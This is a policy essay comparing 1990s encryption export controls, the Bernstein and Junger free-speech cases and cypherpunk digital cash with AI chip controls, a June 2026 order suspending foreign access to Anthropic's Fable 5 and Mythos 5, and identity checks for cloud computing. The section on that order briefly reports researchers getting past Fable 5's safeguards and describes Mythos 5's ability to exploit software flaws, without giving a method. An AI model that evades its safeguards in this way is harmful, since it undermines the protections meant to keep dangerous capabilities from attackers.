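*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese firms are far better than Soviet ones were at using the technology they obtain. Galeev and Sastry compare the inefficient stockpiling of AI chips by Chinese companies and local governments to the Soviet scramble for computers, but add that Beijing is trying to allocate resources better. China also hires engineers from ASML and TSMC, and can retaliate by withholding rare earths. Allies are harder to keep in line now because China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan,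 South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about a tenth of CoCom members' trade. Even in the Cold War, allies resented American pressure. Krige and Daniels, two historians of export controls, recall that the Reagan administration tried to force British, French and West German firms to break contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline, and had to back down when their governments resisted.

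Chip controls have one advantage over the controls broken in the Toshiba case. A shipyard can use a milling machine to make propellers for years, so a single illegal sale did lasting harm. An AI developer that relies on smuggling has to keep doing it, because it needs thousands of chips and then newer ones to keep up. Machines that make chips are closer to the Toshiba case, since SMIC's older ASML machines are already in China and will go on producing chips whatever new rules Washington passes.

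### What a delay is worth

Supporters of the controls often concede that China will eventually make its own advanced chips. Rasser says the controls buy time, and that what matters is how America and its allies use it. The National Research Council said much the same about encryption in 1996.

Each year that export controls delayed encryption was useful in itself, because intelligence agencies could read another year of unencrypted messages. Delaying China's AI also has some value each year, for instance if its armed forces have fewer chips, but the larger claims for chip controls depend on something decisive happening before the delay ends. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts two views on this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, when China would still be short of chips. Ben Thompson,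 who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, doubts that the controls will hold if such AI takes a decade or more. By then China may have a complete chip industry, and American firms will have lost revenue from sales to China. The Center also warns that China might have less to lose by attacking Taiwan once it no longer depends on Taiwanese factories.

The length of the delay depends on the measure. Huawei's output in 2026 is about a twenty-sixth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate a 26-fold increase takes about three and a half years. China's real shortfall is smaller, because it also has smuggled and legally bought chips. For the quality of the best models, Time reports a lag of seven months.

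The controls do not explain all of either gap. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites a forecast that large American technology firms will invest $791 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $118 billion, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, almost the same ratio. China's lower spending could explain why it has fewer chips, but Chinese firms might well have spent more if they had been allowed to buy what they wanted.

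The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tries to estimate how much computing power the controls withhold from China. It argues that three million H200s would give China more than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that Huawei's output would still be less than half of Nvidia's even if it increased a hundredfold by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which put Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000, since a hundred times that is almost four times what Nvidia will produce in 2026. The H200 estimate is more plausible, as three million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output.

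Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's in performance until at least 2030, and thinks China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before then. If that is right and powerful AI arrives this decade, the controls will have kept China short of chips when it mattered most. If powerful AI arrives well into the 2030s, Lewis's prediction is much more likely to come true.

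## Code as speech, and export controls on access to AI models

Some opponents of the encryption controls argued that the controls were unconstitutional whether or not they worked. They said source code is writing, so requiring programmers to get a licence before publishing it violates the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Three plaintiffs made this argument in court in the 1990s. It came up again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from accessing two of Anthropic's AI models.

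### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised a cipher called Snuffle. He built it around a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a short string of characters. The export rules covered ciphers but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this was absurd, because it is easy to turn a hash function into a cipher. His source code, the program as a person writes and reads it, filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself because it left out the hash function. He wanted to publish it with a scientific paper and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

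In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal court in San Francisco, was the first judge to treat source code as speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Over the next 16 months she ruled against the State Department's licensing rules and then against the Commerce Department rules that replaced them. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where a three-judge panel upheld her 2–1 in May 1999.

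In her majority opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. The government argued that source code is different because it can run a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it into object code, the machine's own instructions. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license conversation.

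Fletcher objected mainly to the procedure. Lawyers call a rule that people need a licence to publish a prior restraint, because the government stops them from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards, and American courts rarely allow one without strict safeguards. Officials could refuse an encryption licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a limit she thought "little better than no constraint at all". They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the president, and no judge could review a refusal. She stressed that her ruling was narrow, saying that much software expresses nothing and giving no opinion on object code.

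Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who obtained it wanted to hide their messages, not discuss mathematics. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to him, but not have them overturned for everyone. Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, saw some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

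On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the appeal. The government freed most encryption exports in January 2000, and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel without a rehearing. Bernstein argued that the remaining rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 Patel ruled that he had no standing because he had not shown the kind of harm that entitles a person to sue.

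The State Department allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing the same code. His appeal within the department failed when the U.S. State Department (1995) confirmed that the disk was a "defense article". Karn then sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected his constitutional claims. Richey opened his opinion by calling the suit a classic example of how people invoke the courts needlessly. By the time Karn's court appeal was under way, President Clinton had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules.

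Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed an export licence. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but said he might need a licence for an electronic copy. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to the class, since teaching them could count as a deemed export.

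A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998, for reasons much like Nelson's. The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. He thought a program's practical function mattered later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. National security might outweigh free speech, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. Martin did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test, because they too had changed, and returned the case to the lower court.

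The government rewrote its rules during each of the three appeals, and no appeals court issued a final ruling on whether the licensing system was constitutional. Martin's ruling that source code is protected still stands, but it binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Activists more often cite the Bernstein opinion, which the Ninth Circuit withdrew.

### The order of 12 June 2026

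In early June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a very capable model called Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations and gave Fable 5 safeguards meant to block dangerous requests for this kind of work.

Three days after the release, on the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Netscape had faced a milder version of this problem with its free browser download in the 1990s.

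The government acted after another American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A different explanation, from a single source, is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions this report but adds that Anthropic says nobody had raised the matter with it.

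On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department ended the whole order on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again to everyone, and Mythos 5 to roughly a hundred vetted American organisations.

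### The legal doubts

Besides publishing its control list, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department uses these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes before it issues a public rule. It had never before used one against every foreigner in the world at once.

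The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The firm granted that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about those agencies. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick used it to require licences even for ordinary users from countries such as Canada.

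Mayer Brown also doubted that an AI model counts as "technology" under the export rules, which define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item. Even the abandoned diffusion rule covered model weights but not models as such.

The government would have the most trouble showing that using a model over the internet is an export at all. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner run software on a remote computer is not an export if he does not receive the software's source code or the technology behind it. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

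The same doubt applies to the deemed-export rule. A foreign engineer who has seen the drawings for a thermal camera may be able to build one at home, but a foreign customer of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, which are not enough to build another Fable 5. This distinction is imperfect, because rivals can train their own models on large numbers of such answers. The rule makes more sense for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom presumably work with the weights and training methods, but it would treat researchers who helped make the model as foreign recipients of it.

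Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. Since the department lifted the order within three weeks, the suit may end without a ruling on the main question, as the encryption cases did.

### The crypto wars comparison

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to the commerce secretary. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) counts 54 security leaders among its signatories, and Fortune (2026) reported on 15 June that about 100 professionals had signed. They argued that the order took the best tools away from people who defend computers while Chinese models were improving quickly. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two other Anthropic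 models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same work. Software companies made the same foreign availability argument in the 1990s.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, signed the letter and also wrote the firm's post *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had sent her the paper describing the bypass, and she appears to have been the only outside expert to read it. She thought the researchers had made the kind of request that defenders make every day, and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at repairing software. She joked about printing the request on a 1990s-style T-shirt with "this shirt is a munition" on the back.

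Moussouris had also dealt with a later export control that went wrong. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in coordinating export controls, agreed to restrict "intrusion software", but they drafted the rule so broadly that it covered people who report security flaws or respond to attacks. She spent years on the American team that negotiated exemptions for them.

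The comparison with encryption is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Stamos himself told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a discovered flaw into a fully autonomous attack. If so, the availability of other models is a good reason not to restrict Fable 5, but a weaker reason not to restrict Mythos 5. Moussouris expected many foreign and freely downloadable models to catch up with both within months, in which case a ban on either would achieve a short delay at best.

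Corgea, a company that sells security software, wrote that "we already ran this experiment" in the crypto wars and that controls had mainly hindered law-abiding people. However, it admitted that a hosted model is easier to control than a cipher. Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP once people had copied it, whereas Anthropic cut off its customers around the world on the night it got the letter. The cypherpunks' prediction that governments could not stop the spread of code was about files and does not cover a service that runs on one company's computers.

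### Weights, hosted models and free speech

Published model weights, unlike a hosted service, are as hard to recall as PGP was. The table lists four things a government might restrict. No court appears to have ruled on a free speech claim about access to an AI model, so the last column is a judgement based on the encryption cases.

| Restricted item | Can the developer withdraw it? | 1990s counterpart | Free speech claim |
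|---|---|---|---|
| Published source code | No | The programs of Bernstein and Junger | Strong |
| Published weights | No | PGP in the form that users ran | Plausible |
| Secret weights | Yes, unless somebody steals them | Unpublished design data | Weak |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes, immediately | No close one | Uncertain |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had supported Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. It conceded that AI models raise new questions and that their dangers might eventually justify some limits. Its slogan that "code is speech" does little to settle whether access to models is protected. Fletcher and Martin protected source code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights this way. A computer uses them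 directly, so they are more like object code. Fletcher gave no opinion on object code because nobody had shown her that cryptographers used it to express ideas.

A developer that publishes its weights could try to show this for AI. Researchers download weights to study how a model works, test it for faults and adapt it. Bernstein won over two judges with sworn statements from experts, including Zimmermann and Bruce Schneier, the author of *Applied Cryptography*. AI researchers could provide similar statements. The government would answer that most people download weights to use them, as Nelson argued about encryption.

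A licensing rule would put the publisher of an open model in Bernstein's position, because it would need permission before publishing. Anthropic, by contrast, sells answers from its Claude models without publishing their weights, and the Ninth Circuit panel distinguished a restriction on scientific ideas from one on encryption products. Customers might claim a right to receive the answers, or Anthropic might claim that the answers are its own speech, but both arguments go well beyond the 1990s cases.

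So far publishers have had little to sue over. The export rules generally exempt published software, although the government denied this exemption to encryption in the 1990s. The diffusion rule did not apply to published weights. If the government did require a licence to publish weights, it would probably rely on national security. Fletcher noted that the Supreme Court might permit a prior restraint to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and that the government had not claimed this about encryption. It could make a better case against a model that helped people create a pandemic virus. Under Martin's approach, the government would also have to show that the restriction reduced the danger, which would be difficult if anybody could download an equally capable Chinese model.

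Fletcher's objections to the licensing procedure apply much more easily to the June order. Lutnick's letter contained no specific account of the danger, and Anthropic could not point to any published standard it had failed to meet. But Fletcher reached those objections only after deciding that the encryption rules restricted speech, so they would not help Anthropic much unless a court first agreed that access to Fable 5 was speech.

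Anthropic might do better with a different First Amendment claim, that the June order punished it for its public positions. The government may not do that, whether or not software is speech. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation suspected that the June order was further punishment, but acknowledged that it might have been a misguided security measure.

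### What Anthropic and safety organisations had asked for

On the night of the order, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government had instead sent it a private letter under a law written for exports.

Many safety researchers had hoped to avoid this kind of dispute by regulating chips, which would let governments act before a dangerous model existed. The June order came after Anthropic had trained and released Fable 5. It also restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with most of the dangers that worry safety organisations. An American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can, and a model that escapes human control is dangerous whoever is using it. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the order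 would have left Fable 5 available to more than 300 million Americans.

Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, it would essentially stop all developers from releasing new ones. Some people who want AI development to pause might welcome that. But the order applied to one company, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. On 2 June the president had set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government new models to test before release. Anthropic said the US government had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Other developers may conclude they have little to gain from cooperating in this way, or from warning the public about their own models as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

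Hoefer describes two ways officials could decide when to restrict a model. They could ask whether it lets an enemy do something that other available models do not. Anthropic and the open letter's signatories defended Fable 5 on this basis. Or officials could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. He thinks critics underrate the second approach, because a government that waits for proof may act too late to stop an ability from spreading. This is a strong argument for caution before a developer publishes a model's weights. It is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, although attackers keep whatever they have already learned from it.

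Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control on the models it is concerned about, using a temporary category in the export rules for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know in advance what needed a licence. Officials would need to set a threshold, as they did with key length and chip speed. Those are simple to measure, but how much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill, the other software connected to the model, and whether the attacker can get past its safeguards.

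## From anonymous digital cash to identity checks for cloud computing

When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had to switch them off for everybody because it could not tell which customers were foreign. Since 2021 American officials have wanted companies that rent out computers to be able to identify their foreign customers, and some AI safety researchers also want those companies to know who is training large models. The cypherpunks, by contrast, spent much of the 1990s designing payment systems in which nobody would need to know who a customer was.

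### Why cypherpunks wanted untraceable payments

Somebody who buys a magazine with cash, as in Eric Hughes's example, leaves no record. If she pays by card, her bank records the date, amount and shop. One entry is harmless, but several years of them show which doctors she sees, which causes she gives to and where she stays when she travels.

Hal Finney made this case in "Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash", an article for *Extropy* in 1993. Card companies recorded purchases, telephone companies recorded calls and banks kept copies of cheques, and he thought the danger grew as people matched one database against another. He wanted electronic payment systems that never created these records. In November 1992 he had told the cypherpunks that a computer could be "a tool to liberate and protect people, rather than to control them".

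David Chaum, an American cryptographer, had worked out in 1982 how to build such a system. His invention, the blind signature, lets a bank sign a digital coin without seeing it. Chaum compared it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip inside.

His method uses RSA. In a toy version, the bank publishes n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps a third number, d = 7, secret. After each calculation, everyone divides by 33 and keeps only the remainder. The bank signs a number by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, because the three values are chosen so that cubing undoes the seventh power. A real n has hundreds of digits, so outsiders cannot work out d. Suppose Alice wants a one-dollar coin.

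1. Alice picks a serial number for the coin, 5, and a secret blinding factor, 2.
2. She cubes the blinding factor, which gives 8, and multiplies that by 5. The result is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. She sends the bank the 7.
3. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs the 7. Its seventh power is 823,543, which leaves 28.
4. Alice divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14, the bank's signature on 5.
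5. She gives a shop the pair 5 and 14. The shop cubes 14, gets 2,744, finds that the remainder is 5 and accepts the coin.

Dividing by 2 works because the bank undid Alice's cubing of the 2 when it raised her number to the seventh power, so 28 was twice the signature on 5.

The bank has seen only 7 and 28. When the shop deposits 5 and 14, the bank can tell that the signature is its own but not whose account the coin came from. A customer with the serial number 8 and the blinding factor 14 would also have sent the bank 7. With numbers of realistic size, practically every serial number has a blinding factor that would have produced the same request, so the bank's records do not help it identify the customer. It might still guess from the timing if only one customer withdrew money that day.

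Since the bank cannot read what it signs, it uses a different key for each value of coin. Anyone can copy a file, so the bank also keeps a list of spent serial numbers, which the shop checks before handing over the goods. A forger could pick any number, cube it and claim that the original number is the bank's signature on the result, so genuine serial numbers have to follow a pattern that the result would almost never match by chance.

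Chaum's system gave buyers more anonymity than sellers. A shop had to deposit the coins it received, so the bank knew how much it had taken in, and a buyer could prove whom she had paid. Chaum counted bribes, tax evasion and black markets among the faults of ordinary cash, whereas Timothy May looked forward to trade that governments could not tax. Chaum's company, DigiCash, signed up few banks and went bankrupt in 1998.

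His coins also needed a bank, which a government could license or close. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates Wei Dai's alternative, b-money, to about November 1998. By then he had posted to the cypherpunks for several years about anonymous cash, anonymous credit and reputation. Every participant would keep a copy of all the accounts, listed under public keys instead of names. To pay, a participant would sign an order and broadcast it, and everyone would update their copies. Anyone could create money by solving a computing problem, in an amount that matched the cost of the work. Dai thought this impractical because it needed a broadcast channel that nobody could jam, so he described another version in which a smaller group kept the accounts and lost a deposit if they cheated.

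Nick Szabo devised bit gold at about the same time. It also turned computing work into money. Each puzzle would come from the solution to the last one, and a public registry would record who owned each solution. Szabo was less concerned with hiding payments than with removing the need to trust an issuer, who might create too much money.

Bitcoin, whose 2008 design paper cites b-money, put similar ideas into practice, but it publishes every payment. Officials could not control the software, so they regulated the businesses that connected it to the banks. Many governments now require exchanges, where most people buy bitcoin, to identify their customers.

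### How banks identify their customers

When someone opens an account at an American bank, the bank records their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, usually a Social Security number. It verifies these using a passport, driving licence or database, and checks the name against government lists. If the customer is a company, the bank identifies anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it and someone who runs it. The bank then monitors the account and reports cash transactions above $10,000 and any suspicious activity to the Treasury. The law forbids it to tell customers that it has reported their activity as suspicious.

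Most of this know-your-customer (KYC) system was created after the cypherpunk movement began. In December 1998 banking regulators proposed a rule called "Know Your Customer", which would have had banks work out each customer's normal transactions and look for departures from them. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Libertarian Party campaigned against it, and the regulators received about a quarter of a million comments, nearly all hostile. They withdrew the rule in March 1999. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required identity checks in the Patriot Act. The people who wanted private payments had therefore lost their dispute with the government within two years of January 2000, when the people who wanted private messages won their main one.

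### From hackers to AI training runs

The proposed identity checks would apply to "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent computers from a cloud company by the hour and run their own software on them.

The White House issued the first order on 19 January 2021, the day before Donald Trump's first term ended. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Officials were concerned about hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could obtain their details. Some rented through foreign resellers who kept no record of their customers.

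In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers. Until the department set its own threshold, a model counted as large if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than anyone had publicly announced in one place at the time.

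The same month, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which borrowed the idea from banking for safety reasons, to give governments early warning of sudden advances in AI. They also thought cloud rental was easier to control than chip sales, because a government can limit how much computing power a customer uses and a provider can cut the customer off at any time, whereas a chip stays with its buyer. They proposed a threshold that officials would keep adjusting so that checks would apply only to frontier developers. Heim later co-wrote the 2024 paper on governing compute with Girish Sastry.

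The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a single rule to carry out both orders. Every customer, even one on a free trial, would have had to give a name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the internet addresses used to manage the account. The provider would then have determined which customers were foreign and verified only their identities, along with those of any foreigner who controlled a customer company or owned at least a quarter of it. The bureau let each provider choose its own method, and dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers because commenters found it too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and to say what they would do if a check failed, such as refusing the account. The law firm Steptoe,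 in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, noted that this closely resembled banks' identification programmes.

The provider would also have had to file a report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a model above the threshold, or might do so. The bureau counted deliberate ignorance as knowledge. An American company that invested in a foreign start-up by giving it computing credits would have had to report too, if it had reason to expect the start-up to use them for such training. The report would have covered the customer's identity and payment details (including any cryptocurrency wallet), the estimated number of operations, the planned dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected its weights, and any theft of weights in the previous four years.

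A cloud company already has some of this information, because to bill a customer it must know which chips they rented and for how long. From that it can calculate the maximum amount of computation the customer could have done. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 30 days perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. The company generally does not see the customer's program or data. Steady use of every chip and heavy traffic between them suggest training, but from the bill alone the company could not tell a training run from a chatbot with millions of users. The customer would have to supply the rest, and the company would have to trust them, unless cryptographic proofs eventually let customers prove their claims without disclosing their work.

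The bureau seems never to have finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports, but his own 2021 order stayed in place. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed.

### Renting chips that China cannot buy

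Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but a Chinese company that cannot import an H100 can often rent time on one in another country. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the export rules still did not directly cover cloud access in July 2026, though the November rule on foreign data centres has since begun to change that. Americans may already need a licence to help train a model if they know that it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China.

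The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of advanced chips when that use threatened national security or foreign policy, but it would not by itself require cloud companies to identify anyone. Mike Lawler introduced it in the House and Dave McCormick in the Senate. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by a data-centre contractor, reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22. The bill was still before Congress in July 2026.

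The department can already attach conditions to chip export licences, and the Bureau of Industry and Security used this power in its H200 rule of January 2026 to require customer checks. An American exporter must obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer will keep military users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the bureau's permission to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application.

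These conditions make the buyer responsible for its own customers, as the 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies responsible for their resellers. But here a Chinese company would do the checking for the US government, which the Chinese government distrusts. The bureau says it will routinely confirm what applicants tell it, but not how it would do so inside China. It expected about 100 extra licence applications a year to add 28 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That seems far too low for a list of foreign cloud customers and an account of the buyer's procedures. The conditions have had little chance to work because Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China.

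| | Bank account | 2024 cloud proposal | H200 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the supplier checks | Every customer, and a company's main owners | Details from every customer; verification of foreign ones | The Chinese buyer, which must check its own cloud customers |
| What prompts a report | Large cash transactions and suspicious activity | A foreign customer's large training run | Every licence application |
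| Position | In force | Apparently never finished | In force, with no sales by Nvidia |

Avellar and Grunewald write that chip exporters' existing checks mostly involve collecting documents: a business name, an address, a date of incorporation, financial statements. They propose that in risky cases exporters also trace a buyer's owners and directors and search corporate filings for links to blacklisted firms. They concede that a skilled smuggler can defeat this with a convincing front company, and that a check before the sale cannot show where the chips go afterwards.

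One proposal is to use cloud companies' billing records and usage logs to audit how much computing power each customer has used. Customers could split their work between several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Objections and replies

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose mostly small and medium-sized members include cloud companies, web hosts and domain registrars, asked the bureau to withdraw the 2024 proposal. It thought the definition of a cloud service was so vague that it might cover blogging platforms, online storage and virtual private networks, which people use to hide their browsing. It also saw no way to restrict the checks to foreigners, since anybody on the internet might be foreign. It thought providers that faced fines or prosecution for a mistake would end up verifying everybody, which would create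 something like a licence to use the internet.

This privacy objection is close to Finney's. A person who blogs under a false name has reasons to keep the blog separate from her passport, and a record linking the two can leak or a government can demand it. Others doubted that the checks would work. The coalition cited the president's own telecommunications advisory committee, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse of American servers by foreign hackers and might annoy allies. The committee includes industry executives, so it was not neutral, but competent hackers do use stolen identities. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a think tank that usually favours the technology industry, accepted the purpose of the 2021 order but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective.

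The coalition also disputed the bureau's cost estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check. A 2022 survey of global banks had found that a KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and a bank's review of a large corporate client is presumably much more thorough than a cloud company's check of somebody's address. But even a $50 check, a tenth of the survey's lower figure, would use up five months' revenue from a customer who rents a small server for $10 a month. A customer renting 10,000 H100s at around $2 an hour each pays enough in 15 minutes to cover a $4,500 check.

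Supporters of checks on AI developers rely on this difference in scale. Under Biden's provisional threshold, the reporting requirement for training runs would at first have applied to almost nobody. The bureau estimated that the whole rule might cover as few as 25 cloud companies, or as many as 1,837 if every telecommunications reseller in the country was included. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen, of the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to found, supported the identity checks but urged the bureau to delay the reports on AI training until allies had similar rules, presumably because customers could otherwise move to foreign clouds.

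The objections and the replies are largely about different rules. A rule meant to catch hackers has to cover nearly every customer, because a hacker needs only one cheap server, and the coalition's complaints about cost and privacy apply to it in full. A rule about training frontier models can exempt almost everyone, because that training takes tens of thousands of chips. The 2024 proposal put both rules into one document, which let opponents of the broad checks attack the narrow reports as well. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on biological weapons, may not need much computing power, so a threshold high enough to protect ordinary customers will also miss some dangerous ones.

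Supporters also cite banking as a precedent. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI, notes that a bank already knows who sold its customer a $9.99 sandwich. The essay calls it strange to accept that but object when chipmakers have to know their customers. It adds that its author knew of no protest against the January 2026 checks from people who called the proposed agreement tyrannical. Those checks apply only to certain chip sales to China, so they are a smaller step than the essay implies. Cypherpunks would also have rejected the banking precedent, and Finney saw such records of people's purchases as the problem to be solved.

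### The buyer of thousands of chips

Finney's argument depended on what payment records reveal about a person's life, but a large chip order reveals very little of that kind, and nothing about an individual's health or politics. At the essay's figure of $40,000 for an H100, 5,000 of them cost $200 million. The buyer is almost certainly a company, and its lenders, landlord and electricity supplier already know who it is. Julian Assange, who had been on the cypherpunks' mailing list, later popularised the slogan "privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful", and by that standard the owner of a large cluster should be transparent.

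May's objection is different and does apply. He wanted trade to be untraceable so that governments could not regulate it, and a government that must approve buyers can refuse them. But this is an argument against any licensing of chips, so anyone who accepts export controls has already rejected it. They can consistently support KYC for large chip orders and oppose it for everyday purchases.

A more practical worry is that the threshold will not stay high. The American reporting limit for cash has been $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that sum bought what roughly $80,000 buys now, so inflation has brought far more ordinary transactions under it without any vote in Congress. A fixed limit on computing power would also cover more activity over time, and the change would be faster. If the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, a training run that costs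 $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s was larger than any announced in October 2023, and the largest data centre now has about 12 times that capacity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reviewing the threshold regularly or tying it to the amount of computing power the world produces each year. Either would solve the problem, provided that officials actually raised the threshold.

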